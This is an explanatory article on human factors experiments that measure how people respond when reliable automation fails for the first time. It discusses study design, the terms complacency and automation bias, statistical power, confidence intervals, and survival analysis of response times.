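# First-Failure Experiments: Measuring How People Respond the First Time Reliable Automation Fails

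## What is a first-failure experiment?

A first-failure experiment tests how people respond when an automated system fails for the first time after working reliably. Participants use automation to help with a task such as flying an aircraft, monitoring air traffic or running an industrial plant, usually in a simulator. The automation works correctly for minutes or hours, then the experimenter makes it fail and records whether the participant notices. These experiments are part of human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and date back at least to the 1990s.

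First-failure experiments are of practical interest because much of the operator's remaining job in an automated cockpit or control room is to catch the rare failure. Wickens (2001), in *Attention to safety and the psychology of surprise*, observed that surprising, atypical events often trigger aviation accidents, while most psychological research on attention deals with typical or average behaviour. A reaction time averaged over several hundred trials contains almost no information about the one trial that surprised the participant.

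A first failure is the first error a participant encounters from the automation in an experiment, after a period in which it worked correctly. That period is called the reliable run, and researchers measure it in minutes or in correct outputs. Researchers usually suspect that people handle a first failure worse than they would handle the same failure if it followed an earlier one, either missing it more often or reacting later. The first-failure effect is this increase in misses or delay. It is difficult to measure, partly because of how a session has to run.

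### A session from training to questions

Most studies follow roughly the same sequence of steps, and an experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), reported in *Misuse of automation*, includes all of them. Training comes first, because people who cannot do the job unaided cannot spot a mistake in it. The 88 engineering students spent about four hours learning to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system and to find and repair seven possible faults by hand. On a second day they took a 45-minute test, and only those who passed continued.

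On the third day, the experimenters introduced an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis whenever a fault occurred and carried out the repair if the participant confirmed it. They said the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told participants to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it. Participants could do this by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which opened that reading for ten seconds. The experimenters also announced five blocks of 30 minutes, although no group worked through all five, to stop participants from guessing when the end was near. Details like these matter because they shape expectancy, meaning how likely a participant thinks a failure is.

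The reliable run follows. Some of the students saw the aid give 5 correct diagnoses in half an hour, and others saw it give 20 in two hours. Meanwhile, they had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon as soon as it appeared. Such side tasks are common because a participant with nothing else to do might simply watch the aid. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, found that people check automation too little when manual tasks compete with it for their attention.

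At the end of the run, the aid displayed a wrong diagnosis. It looked like all the others, but the underlying readings did not match it.

The experimenter also has to set a time window for the response. In an air traffic task, the window might close when two aircraft get too close to each other. In the spacecraft task, it closed when the participant confirmed or rejected the diagnosis, and the program then stopped. The participant immediately answered questions about which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and what those readings had shown.

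Across all groups, 11 of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis, but an error count alone would not show how their cases differed. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but confirmed the diagnosis anyway, and could give no clear reason.

### Misses, and the words for explaining them

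A detection is a response within the allowed time that shows the participant noticed the failure. A miss is the absence of such a response, and the miss rate is the share of participants or events with a miss.

The response that an experiment measures depends on how the automation fails. If the system gives wrong advice, as the spacecraft aid did, the participant detects the failure by rejecting the advice. If the system gives no alert when one was due, the participant has to find the problem unprompted. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) used the second kind of failure in a simulated air traffic task, where automation that normally found and resolved conflicts between aircraft missed one. Researchers call it a commission error when a person follows wrong advice, and an omission error when a person fails to act because no alert came. Avoiding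 each error requires something different from the participant, so a miss rate for one kind of failure does not carry over to the other.

Complacency and automation bias are two explanations of a miss. Complacency is checking automation too little, and automation bias is following its output instead of checking for oneself. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) noted that the two overlap, since a person who accepts a recommendation without verifying it behaves much like a person who neglects to monitor an autopilot. Neither term means the same as "miss". For example, the four students who took in too little of what they saw had still opened every reading, so they had checked fully if checking is measured by mouse clicks.

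### Why one person supplies one observation

A first-failure experiment can't average repeated measurements of the same person, as a psychologist can when measuring how fast someone presses a button two hundred times. A participant who notices the failure now knows from experience, and not just from the instructions, that the system can fail. If the experimenter stages the same failure again ten minutes later, the participant will be in a different state of mind.

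The spacecraft experiment illustrates the difference. Some students received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session and then worked for two more hours. Reichenbach and colleagues compared them with students who worked just as long without an early error. After the early error, trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students' increased checking did not decline during the session. Over the two hours, they opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, against 92.0% in the other group. That gap is modest, since both groups checked a great deal, but a single error was enough to produce it.

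The case is less clear when a participant misses the failure. In the spacecraft task, a wrong repair left the alarm red, so even the students who had followed the bad advice found out it was wrong. But when an alerting system fails to flag a problem and the participant misses it too, the participant may never learn of the failure, and may be as unprepared for the second one as for the first.

Aviation researchers meet the same limit when they study off-nominal events, which are rare events outside normal operations, such as another aircraft on the runway. Many of these events are unrelated to automation. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, noted that simulator studies of such events often yield only one data point per person. In a companion paper, *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) distinguished truly surprising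 events from merely unexpected ones. An obstacle on the last of a series of otherwise uneventful landings is truly surprising. If another system has already failed during the session, a new failure is merely unexpected, even if the pilot has not seen that kind of failure before.

The lasting change after a first failure is also interesting, but it has added to the confusion over names. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a paper on brain responses and trust in automated agents, uses "first failure effect" for the first failure's strong influence on how people deal with the system afterwards, rather than for the extra misses at the first failure itself.

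### Three comparisons under one name

If 40% of participants miss a first failure, researchers must subtract a baseline miss rate from that 40% to calculate an effect. They have used at least three baselines. Here, m is the probability of a miss, with the condition in brackets.

The first-versus-later comparison sets responses to the first failure against responses to later ones:

m(first failure) − m(later failure)

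This difference estimates how much a person's chance of missing a failure falls after they have encountered one, but it also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two events. The later failures may come from the same participants or, as in the spacecraft experiment, from other people who had an extra failure earlier. Hooey and colleagues compared off-nominal events in flight simulators this way and found miss rates of 0.48 for first events and 0.29 for subsequent ones, a difference of 0.19.

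The early-versus-late comparison uses first failures only. One group meets its first failure after a short reliable run, another group after a long one:

m(first failure after a long run) − m(first failure after a short run)

Here every participant is meeting a first failure, so the difference between the two conditions measures only the effect of a longer run of correct outputs. A researcher who believes that reliance builds up with each correct output would expect a positive difference. A difference of zero would show only that a long run is no worse than a short one, not that being first is harmless.

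In the automated-versus-manual comparison, some people have automation and others do the task themselves, and both groups face the same event:

m(event with automation) − m(same event without automation)

The people without automation face only the underlying problem, such as a faulty valve or converging aircraft, and either find it or miss it. The difference between the two groups therefore estimates how much having relied on the automation harms detection when it fails. This comparison involves no second failure and doesn't require runs of different lengths.

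An invented example shows how these quantities differ. An alerting tool for air traffic controllers misses one pair of aircraft on converging courses. Four groups of 100 people are given that same pair, and for simplicity, chance doesn't affect the results.

| Group | Before the critical conflict | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Short run | 10 minutes with the tool, no errors | 40 of 100 |
| Long run | 60 minutes with the tool, no errors | 40 of 100 |
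| Earlier error | 60 minutes with the tool, one error near the start | 20 of 100 |
| By hand | 60 minutes of finding conflicts without the tool | 35 of 100 |

The first-versus-later difference is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, the early-versus-late difference is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, and the automated-versus-manual difference is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. People could plausibly behave this way. They might come to rely on the tool within ten minutes, so another fifty make no difference. One error might be enough to make them start looking for themselves. And the conflict might be hard to see in any case, so people without the tool miss it nearly as often. A researcher who ran only the two groups with error-free runs would report no first-failure effect, while a colleague who replaced the short-run group with the group that had an earlier error would report that people miss a first failure twice as often as a later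 one.

The two measures can disagree in the same way in real data. In the spacecraft experiment, 9 of the 44 students for whom the critical wrong diagnosis was the first error followed it, compared with 2 of the 44 who had already met an error. First-versus-later is about 0.16, which is statistically significant. Among the students meeting their first error, 6 of 22 followed it after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. Early-versus-late is about −0.14, the opposite of what we would expect if reliance grew with the run of correct diagnoses, though chance could easily produce a gap of three people.

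In the same counts, the split between first and second errors was 6 to 0 after the short session and 3 to 2 after the long one, so nearly all of the difference between first and later errors came from the students who had worked for only half an hour. Perhaps people gradually forget what an early error taught them. However, checking stayed steady over the two hours, which is evidence against that, and with 22 people in each group the pattern may well be due to chance.

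Sometimes the comparisons agree. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) reports a flight simulation in which participants steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time. They were worse at catching a single failure of the automation than at catching engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Both differences are consistent with a first-failure effect. But the same decline over the session appeared in a group that did only a simple visual vigilance task, watching a display for a rare signal. Fading attention could therefore explain some of the difference between early and late failures, whatever participants thought of the automation.

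Each of the three comparisons has its own confound, a second difference between the conditions that could also affect the result. A later failure usually comes after more practice and fatigue as well as after a warning, and it may be a different kind of failure. After a long reliable run, a person has also been working for a long time.

The causes are harder to tell apart with so little data. When each person gives only one yes or no, a group of 22 gives 22 answers, and one participant who happens to glance at the right dial changes the miss rate by almost five percentage points. Many studies therefore have little statistical power, the probability of getting a significant result when a real effect exists.

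The failure may also not surprise participants. The students in the spacecraft task had been told that the aid was imperfect, and people who volunteer for an experiment on automation may suspect that something will go wrong. Bowden and colleagues used instructions alone to change what participants expected, and the single failure came when they had been led to expect either high or low reliability. Those expecting low reliability were better at detecting it. Two people can therefore experience the same first failure after the same reliable run but differ in how surprised they are, and a record of hits and misses does not measure that difference.

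## How much can a study learn from one yes-or-no answer per participant?

If twelve people each experience one failure, the experimenter gets twelve yes-or-no answers. These can show that trained people sometimes miss a visible failure, but they are too few to show how often, or whether people are more likely to miss a failure because it is their first.

Hooey and colleagues, citing Wickens's 2001 paper on surprise, warned that a single data point per pilot makes it hard to draw valid conclusions or to generalise to other events. *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, by Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, says that even a well-designed simulation may involve only 8 to 10 pilots, which is often adequate for routine performance but too few for statistical power on off-nominal events. The difference arises because each pilot supplies many measurements of routine flying but only one of surprise.

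### How uncertain is a single miss rate?

Suppose 6 of 12 people miss a failure. The best estimate of the miss rate is 50%, but another twelve people from the same population would probably give a different count. The standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary from sample to sample:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the miss rate and n the number of people. With p = 0.5 and n = 12, the standard error is 0.14, or 14 percentage points. Estimates usually fall within about two standard errors of the true value, so a simple 95% interval is 50% plus or minus 28 points, or 22% to 78%.

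The simple interval is misleading when nobody misses the failure. The estimated rate and standard error are then both zero, so the interval has no width, even though only twelve people were tested. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed rate. It includes every possible rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. For 6 misses in 12 people, it runs from about 25% to 75%, so the researcher can't tell whether a quarter of people miss this failure or three quarters do.

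If the true miss rate is m, the chance that all twelve people catch the failure is (1 − m)¹². That chance falls to 5% when m is about 0.22, so a study with no misses is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 22% (a one-sided 95% limit). To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of operators would miss a failure, a company would have to test 299 people without a single miss.

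When Hooey and colleagues compared phases of flight, departures had the highest miss rate, 50%, but they warned readers that this figure came from one study with eight pilots. Four misses among eight people give a Wilson interval of about 22% to 78%. The miss rates for cruise (47%) and approach (39%) are well inside that interval, so the data give no good reason to rank departures as worse than either.

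Chance doesn't explain every difference between small studies, however. Reichenbach and colleagues wrote that in earlier experiments with the same simulated spacecraft, the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 75%. In one of these, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 17 of 23 participants (74%) followed it, with an interval of 54% to 87%. In the later experiment, 9 of 44 students followed the first wrong diagnosis they met, with an interval of 11% to 35%. These intervals are so far apart that something about the experiments must have differed, such as the training or the details of the fault. A difference this large is detectable even with small samples, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to tell which one caused it.

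Adding participants narrows the confidence interval slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Near a miss rate of 50%, a researcher needs about 96 participants for a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, and about four times as many for five.

### Testing a difference between two groups

A first-failure effect is a difference between two miss rates, and both are uncertain. Researchers usually test the difference by calculating the p-value, the probability that chance would produce a difference at least as large if the two groups had the same true miss rate. By convention, a result is called significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Early studies did not always include a test. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price found that pilots were more likely to miss an aircraft on the runway when flying with a head-up display, which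 projects flight data onto the forward view. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that no inferential statistics supported the comparison.

The chi-square test is one of two common tests for yes-or-no data. Suppose 8 of 12 people in one group miss a first failure and 3 of 12 in another group miss a later one. There are 11 misses in total, so if the groups did not differ, the researcher would expect 5.5 misses and 6.5 detections in each. For each of the four counts, the researcher squares the difference between observed and expected, then divides by the expected count. The four results add up to 4.20, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 0.05 level, and the p-value is 0.04.

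The chi-square test is an approximation because it uses a smooth curve to represent whole-number counts. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by keeping the totals fixed and counting all the ways to distribute 11 misses among 24 people. The first group has 8 or more of the misses in 5.0% of them, and the second group does in another 5.0%. The p-value is therefore 0.10, so the same 24 answers are significant by the chi-square test but not by Fisher's, though both tests are standard.

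The spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues is large for this field, but its main comparison, 9 of 44 students against 2 of 44, is also close to the threshold for significance. The p-value is 0.024 by the chi-square test and 0.049 by Fisher's exact test. If one more of the students who had met an earlier error had followed the advice, the chi-square p-value would have been 0.06, and the difference would not have been significant by either test.

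### How many people would be enough?

The number of people a study needs depends on the size of the effect. We can roughly estimate that size from simulator studies pooled by Hooey and colleagues, who found miss rates of 48% for first off-nominal events and 29% for later ones. The gap was wider for events outside the cockpit window, with miss rates of 50% and 23%.

Suppose a study compares two groups of n people each, whose true miss rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄. If there were no effect, both groups would share the rate p̄, and the difference between their observed miss rates would have a standard error of √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). The observed difference must exceed 1.96 of these standard errors to be significant.

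When there is an effect, observed differences scatter around the true difference, p₁ − p₂, with a slightly different standard error, √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n). Researchers usually aim for 80% power, so 80% of these observed differences should clear the threshold. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the middle. The true difference therefore has to be 0.84 of the second standard error above the threshold. Setting it equal to that and solving for n gives:

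n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 48% and 29%, p̄ is 0.385. The two terms in the square brackets come to 1.35 and 0.57, and the square of their sum is about 3.67. Dividing by the square of the difference, 0.19² or 0.0361, gives 102 people per group. Because the difference is squared, an effect half as large requires about four times as many people.

The table shows the result for both pairs of rates and the power of smaller groups, calculated with the same approximation. The columns for 22 and 44 people match the group sizes in the spacecraft experiment.

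| True miss rates | People per group for 80% power | Power with 12 per group | Power with 22 per group | Power with 44 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% and 29% | 102 | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| 50% and 23% | 49 | 27% | 46% | 76% |

With 12 people per group, a study will miss the smaller difference about five times out of six. That estimate uses the normal approximation, which is rough for groups this small, but exact calculations also give low power, 17% with the chi-square test and about 9% with Fisher's exact test.

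Small samples are understandable, given the time and money these experiments require. Each student in the spacecraft task attended three days of laboratory sessions and was paid €70. Two groups of 102 would cost more than €14,000 in payments alone and yield 204 yes-or-no answers. Airline pilots are harder to recruit than students, and a realistic flight simulator is much more expensive to run than a program on a desktop computer.

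A study can use fewer participants by giving each person both failures. A test for paired answers then needs about 105 people in total instead of 204, even if a person's first answer doesn't help predict their second. But this reduction is only useful if the second failure is a fair comparison for the first. Testing whether the effect of being first differs between two kinds of failure usually takes far larger samples, because it means estimating a difference between two differences.

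### Why most psychology experiments need fewer people

Twelve participants would be a small sample in many areas of psychology, but not always a hopeless one. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, explained why the number of trials per person matters as well as the number of people. If each participant completes k trials and the researcher averages them, the variance of those averages across participants is:

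variance = between-person variance + within-person variance / k

Between-person variance reflects lasting differences between people, such as some being faster than others. Within-person variance is the variation from one trial to the next in the same person, and averaging over more trials reduces it. Baker and colleagues reanalysed eight data sets, including reaction times and brain recordings, and found that within-person variance was larger than between-person variance in all eight.

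In one of the data sets, 38 people responded to a target that appeared either where a cue had directed their attention or on the other side. They were 51 milliseconds slower when it appeared on the other side. The standard deviation was 41 milliseconds between people and 151 within them. With these values, the formula shows that an experiment with 20 trials per person needs about 11 people for 80% power. With one trial per person, it needs about 76, because a single trial doesn't average out the variation within each person.

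Each participant in a first-failure experiment can give only one answer (k = 1), so detecting the difference between miss rates of 48% and 29% takes about 100 people per group. If a researcher could erase participants' memories and show each of them a first failure 20 times, about 15 people per group would be enough, assuming individual miss rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

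With only one answer per person, researchers also can't tell whether some people are more likely than others to miss a failure. If 50% of participants miss it, half of the participants might always miss it and the other half never, or everyone might have an even chance, depending on where they happened to be looking. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the miss rate. This is 0.25 in both cases, so the data look identical. The difference matters to an airline because selecting or retraining particular people would help only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to observe the same people repeatedly.

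Repeated trials help only if people stay roughly the same between them. Baker and colleagues also looked at 504 people playing a gambling task, choosing cards from good and bad decks. Over all 100 trials, players chose a good deck 54% of the time. But they preferred the bad decks for about the first 20 trials and the good decks for the last 40, so the overall average doesn't show that they learned. Participants in an automation study may change faster, after noticing a single failure.

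### The case for small samples

Some psychologists defend small samples, and first-failure researchers might hope to use their arguments. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, objected to the idea that larger samples are the main way to fix unreliable findings in psychology. They pointed out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting in the nineteenth century by testing only himself, over a vast number of trials. Papers in vision science often report two or three observers, many of them members of the laboratory. In these designs, each person is a complete experiment, and each additional person is a replication.

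Smith and Little argued that vision science shows no sign of the replication crisis in social and cognitive psychology, where many published findings failed to reappear when other researchers repeated the experiments. They credited the number of trials, but also precise measurement, strong mathematical theories and tight control over sources of error. Researchers in the neighbouring field of visual attention are less confident about their own work. Francis and Thunell (2025), in *Low experimental power makes a crisis in visual attention inevitable*, blamed that field's problems on low-power experiments and questionable research practices.

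Whichever view of vision science is right, the defence does not apply to first failures. Three observers who complete a thousand trials each provide 3,000 observations, while twelve pilots who each meet one failure provide twelve. The pilot study has few participants and only one observation of each.

Smith and Little's advice about variation between participants looks more promising. They said researchers too often respond to large variation by adding participants, when they could ask why people vary and try to reduce it. An experimenter could train everyone to the same standard, as Reichenbach and colleagues did, or control where people are looking when the failure occurs. This can make a result easier to interpret, but it won't make a yes-or-no answer more precise. At a miss rate of 50%, the variance of a single answer is 0.25 however alike the participants are. To get more precision,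 the experimenter needs more participants or a more detailed measure, such as response time.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Low-powered studies also tend to overestimate the real effects they detect, as Baker and colleagues noted.

Suppose an experiment has 12 people meeting a first failure and 12 meeting a later one, and the true miss rates are 48% and 29%, a difference of 19 points. The experiment will typically find about 6 misses in the first-failure group and 3 or 4 in the other, which is not a significant difference. If 3 people miss the later failure, at least 8 have to miss the first one for a chi-square test to give a significant result. That is a difference of 42 points, more than twice the true difference.

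| Outcome in 1,000 laboratories | Number | Difference in miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, more misses at the first failure | 174 | 48 points on average, never below 33 |
| Significant, more misses at the later failure | 2 | In the wrong direction |
| Not significant | 824 | Mostly small, in either direction |

The 174 laboratories with the expected result did nothing wrong. But if journals prefer significant results, people will read those laboratories' papers, and a reader who averages their results will think the effect is two and a half times its real size. With 102 people per group, the same calculation gives an average of about 21 points among the significant results, which is hardly an exaggeration.

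The error can spread to the next study. Suppose one team finds that 8 of 12 people missed the first failure and 3 of 12 missed the later one. A second team takes these as the true rates and calculates that it needs 22 people per group for 80% power. With true rates of 48% and 29%, its actual power is 25%. It will probably miss the effect, and the two teams may then look for a difference in method to explain why only one of them found it.

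Bahner and colleagues tested 24 engineering students in two groups and excluded one student for not following the instructions. During training, one group experienced two cases in which the aid failed to raise an alarm, while the other group only heard that failures could happen. When the aid later missed a fault during the main session, 80% of the students who had never experienced a failure overlooked the fault, compared with 18.2% of the others (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.01).

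The percentages fit 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so two of the 23 seem to be missing from this count. The difference is 62 points, with a 95% interval, based on the two Wilson intervals, of about 19 to 81. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, so the experiment is decent evidence that experiencing missed alarms in training helped, but it is much weaker evidence of how much. The lower end of the interval happens to match the 19 points that Hooey and colleagues found across many simulator studies, and the upper end is more than four times that. The true effect in this task could be unusually large, but a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller one.

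### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect

Most of the imaginary laboratories found no significant difference, although the effect was real in all of them. In one, for example, 6 of 12 people missed the first failure and 3 of 12 missed the later one. That two-to-one ratio is close to the true pattern, but the p-value is 0.21. The laboratory would be wrong to report that being first made no difference.

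The interval for the difference is more informative here than the p-value. It runs from 12 points fewer misses at the first failure to 54 points more, so the laboratory's data are compatible with no effect, with the true effect of 19 points, and with an effect more than twice that size.

Reichenbach and colleagues compared first failures after short and long reliable runs. Six of 22 students missed the failure after the short run and 3 of 22 missed it after the long run, a non-significant difference. The 95% interval runs from 36 percentage points fewer misses after the long run to 11 points more. This is evidence against a dramatic increase in misses after a longer run in this task. But an increase from 20% to 30% would matter a great deal in a control room, and the experiment was too small to rule it out. Detecting an increase of that size with 80% power would take 294 people per group.

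To argue for no effect, a researcher has to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall below it. If differences under 10 points don't matter, an interval from −4 to +6 would support the claim. With a dozen people per group, the interval is usually more than 60 points wide, so even a result near zero couldn't support it.

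The same issue has come up in a dispute over the lumberjack effect, the idea that a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) presented data from a process-control simulation that they said contradicted it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with several objections, including the choice of automation and a possible lack of statistical power. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and stood by their doubts about whether the idea applies to complex work. The strength of the objection about power depends on the width of the interval around the estimated effect. If the interval includes a harmful effect large enough to matter, failing to find one is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. If it excludes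 such an effect, the critics have to rely on their other objections.

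## Does timing the response recover information that a yes-or-no answer loses?

Suppose an air traffic tool misses a conflict and participants have 60 seconds to deal with it. If one person steps in after 5 seconds and another after 55, a yes-or-no record counts both as detections. Recording response times preserves the difference, which makes a study of the same size more precise. But participants who never respond have no response time to average.

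### How much does a cut-off discard?

Statisticians call reducing a measurement to two categories dichotomising. To see how much information this loses, suppose that response times (or, more realistically, their logarithms) follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that meeting a first failure shifts the average by a small amount δ. A researcher who compares average times is trying to detect a shift whose size relative to the scatter is δ/σ.

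A researcher who only counts misses sees the miss rate change by about hδ/σ, where h is the height of the standard normal curve at the deadline. The scatter of a yes-or-no answer is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the miss rate. Counting misses therefore multiplies the original ratio by h/√(p(1 − p)), a factor that *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* also gives for memory tests scored as success or failure. The sample size a study needs depends on the square of the ratio, so the share of information that survives is:

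h² / (p(1 − p))

If half the participants miss the deadline, h is 0.399 and a yes-or-no answer keeps 64% of the information in a timed response. A yes-or-no study then needs about 57% more people than a timed one. If 20% miss it, h is 0.280 and the share kept is 49%, so a yes-or-no study needs about twice as many people as a timed one.

Researchers in other fields also tend to underestimate how much information a yes-or-no outcome loses. Erik van Zwet (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, described an analysis of 21,435 clinical trials, two-thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. The yes-or-no trials had more participants on average than the others, yet their estimates were less precise and fewer of their results were significant.

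The formula compares yes-or-no answers with a complete set of times, but an experimenter usually stops timing at the deadline. If someone hasn't responded by then, the experimenter knows only that their time is longer than the deadline. The table shows how much information remains under the same normal model.

| Share with no response by the deadline | Kept by yes-or-no answers | Kept by times up to the deadline |
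|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 82% |
| 20% | 49% | 96% |
| 10% | 34% | 98% |

In the normal model, miss rates of 48% and 29% correspond to a shift of half a standard deviation. Timing the response would reduce the number of people needed per group for 80% power from 102 to about 70. That reduction is worthwhile, but a small study would still have low power. With 12 people per group, power rises only from 15% to about 21%.

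Timing also can't remove the luck in a single response. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had 20 people supervise a simulated self-driving car that drifted off course without warning in each of 192 trials. They modelled how much time each driver left before the car would cross the edge of the lane. About 61% of the variability in that time was between responses by the same driver, and 35% was between drivers.

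### What to do with people who never respond

A response time is censored if the researcher knows only that it exceeds the observation period. An overtaking time is censored in the same way if drone footage ends while the manoeuvre is still under way. *Integrating survival analysis and machine learning for modeling overtaking duration* kept such manoeuvres in the analysis as censored times instead of deleting them, which would have removed long times more often than short ones.

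An invented example with ten people shows how much harm that can do. Each person has 60 seconds to respond to a failure.

| Group | Response times in seconds |
|---|---|
| First failure | 8, 12, 20, no response, no response |
| Later failure | 10, 14, 18, 30, 48 |

Among those who responded, the average response time is 13.3 seconds for the first failure and 24 seconds for the later one. A researcher who reported these averages would conclude that people react faster to a first failure, although two of the five never reacted.

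A survival curve avoids the mistake by plotting the share of people who have not yet responded at each moment. In the usual Kaplan–Meier method, the researcher multiplies the curve by 1 − d/n at each response time, where n is the number of people who had not responded just before that time and d is the number who respond then. For the first-failure group, the curve falls to 4/5 = 0.80 after 8 seconds, to 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 after 12, and to 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 after 20, where it stays until the window closes. For the later failure, it reaches zero at 48 seconds.

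The area under the curve is the restricted mean time, the average time people spend without responding during the window. It is 32 seconds for the first failure and 24 seconds for the later one, so the first-failure group is now 8 seconds slower. Counting each non-responder as 60 seconds gives the same result here, but the 60 seconds is not an estimate of how long those two people would eventually have taken, which is unknown.

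A researcher can test the difference with the log-rank test. At each response, the test compares what happened with what we would expect if everyone still waiting were equally likely to respond next. At 8 seconds, five of the ten people waiting are in the first-failure group, so the expected number of responses from that group is 0.5. At 48 seconds, two of the three people still waiting are in that group, so the expected number is 0.67. Over all eight responses, the expected numbers add up to 4.14, but only three responses came from that group. The p-value is 0.41, which is unsurprising with ten people.

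Fisher's exact test on the misses alone (two of five against none of five) gives p = 0.44, so timing adds almost nothing in this example. The two groups respond at similar speeds for the first 20 seconds and differ mainly after that.

Driving researchers already use these methods. *Effects of driver compensatory behaviour on risks of critical pedestrian collisions* applied survival curves and a log-rank test to drivers with simulated gaps in their vision, some of whom never braked for a pedestrian. In the study by Mole and colleagues, drivers took over before the end of 85.6% of the trials analysed, and the model treated the rest as censored. Many of the censored trials involved gentle drifts, where the driver may have had no reason to act yet, so it would have been wrong to count them all as misses.

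By contrast, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, calculated response times only for the conflicts participants resolved. One group in their air traffic simulation had automation that resolved conflicts itself, and the other had a tool that only highlighted aircraft pairs to check. When the automation failed, the first group took 12.1 seconds longer to step in. The groups did not differ significantly in how many conflicts they resolved, so leaving out the missed conflicts is less likely to have seriously biased the comparison, but a survival analysis could have included them.

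### How the time window changes the answer

Reporting a miss rate requires choosing a deadline, and that choice can determine the result. In the ten-person example, a 9-second window gives four misses out of five for the first failure and five out of five for the later one. At 25 seconds, each group has two misses, and the first failure looks clearly worse only at 60 seconds. Ragland (1992), in *Dichotomizing continuous outcome variables*, showed that the apparent size of an effect and the power to detect it depend on the cut-off. A researcher who tries several windows and reports the most striking one will exaggerate the effect.

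The same pattern can appear in real data. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In some scenarios, the aid became less reliable without notice, and participants pressed a button when they first judged that it had. The researchers applied five cut-offs, between 20 and 100 trials, to the same reports and estimated how far reliability had to fall for people to have a 50% chance of reporting it by each cut-off.

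At 20 trials, the required fall was 2.5 percentage points smaller for an aid that started at 90% reliability than for one that started at 75%. The 20-trial estimates were extrapolations, however, because they exceeded 15 points and the largest fall in the experiment was 10. By 100 trials, the required fall was 2.1 points larger for the aid that started at 90%. Only the differences at 80 and 100 trials were statistically clear, so a researcher who had stopped at 40 trials would have found no clear difference.

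Long windows also collect false alarms. According to the fitted model, a typical participant using the 75% aid had about a 2% chance of reporting a non-existent decline within 20 trials and a 31% chance within 100. A late response to a real failure could be a lucky guess, so an experimenter using a long window needs to know how often people respond when nothing is wrong.

No single response window would suit every task. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review of how drivers take back control from automated cars, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. An experimenter can lengthen the window by making the failure develop more slowly, but this also slows responses. Mole and colleagues found that drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond for each extra second they had before the car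 would leave its lane. A natural deadline, such as the moment two aircraft get too close, is easier to defend than a round number, particularly if the researcher sets it in advance and publishes the whole survival curve.

### Is a miss just a very slow detection?

The calculation that timing could cut a study from 102 to 70 people per group assumes that people who miss the failure are at the slow end of the same distribution as everyone else. That may be wrong, because someone who has stopped checking the automation altogether might not respond in ten minutes, let alone one. In that case, more people could miss a failure because it is their first, while those who notice it respond just as quickly.

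Medical researchers have a similar problem with outcomes such as the number of seizures, where many patients have none. In the comments on his post, van Zwet suggested that a large number of zeros may reflect a separate process, in which case it can make sense to compare the proportion of zeros and, separately, the number of seizures among patients who have any. A first-failure study could likewise report the miss rate alongside the response times of those who noticed the failure.

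However, the response times in that pair are hard to interpret, even if the experimenter assigned people to groups at random. People who notice a first failure may be unusually attentive, while almost everyone notices a later one, so the response times may compare different kinds of people, as in the ten-person example. If the survival curve stays flat long after the last response, that is some evidence that the remaining people would never have responded, but if the observation window closes early, the experimenter can't tell slow people from oblivious ones.

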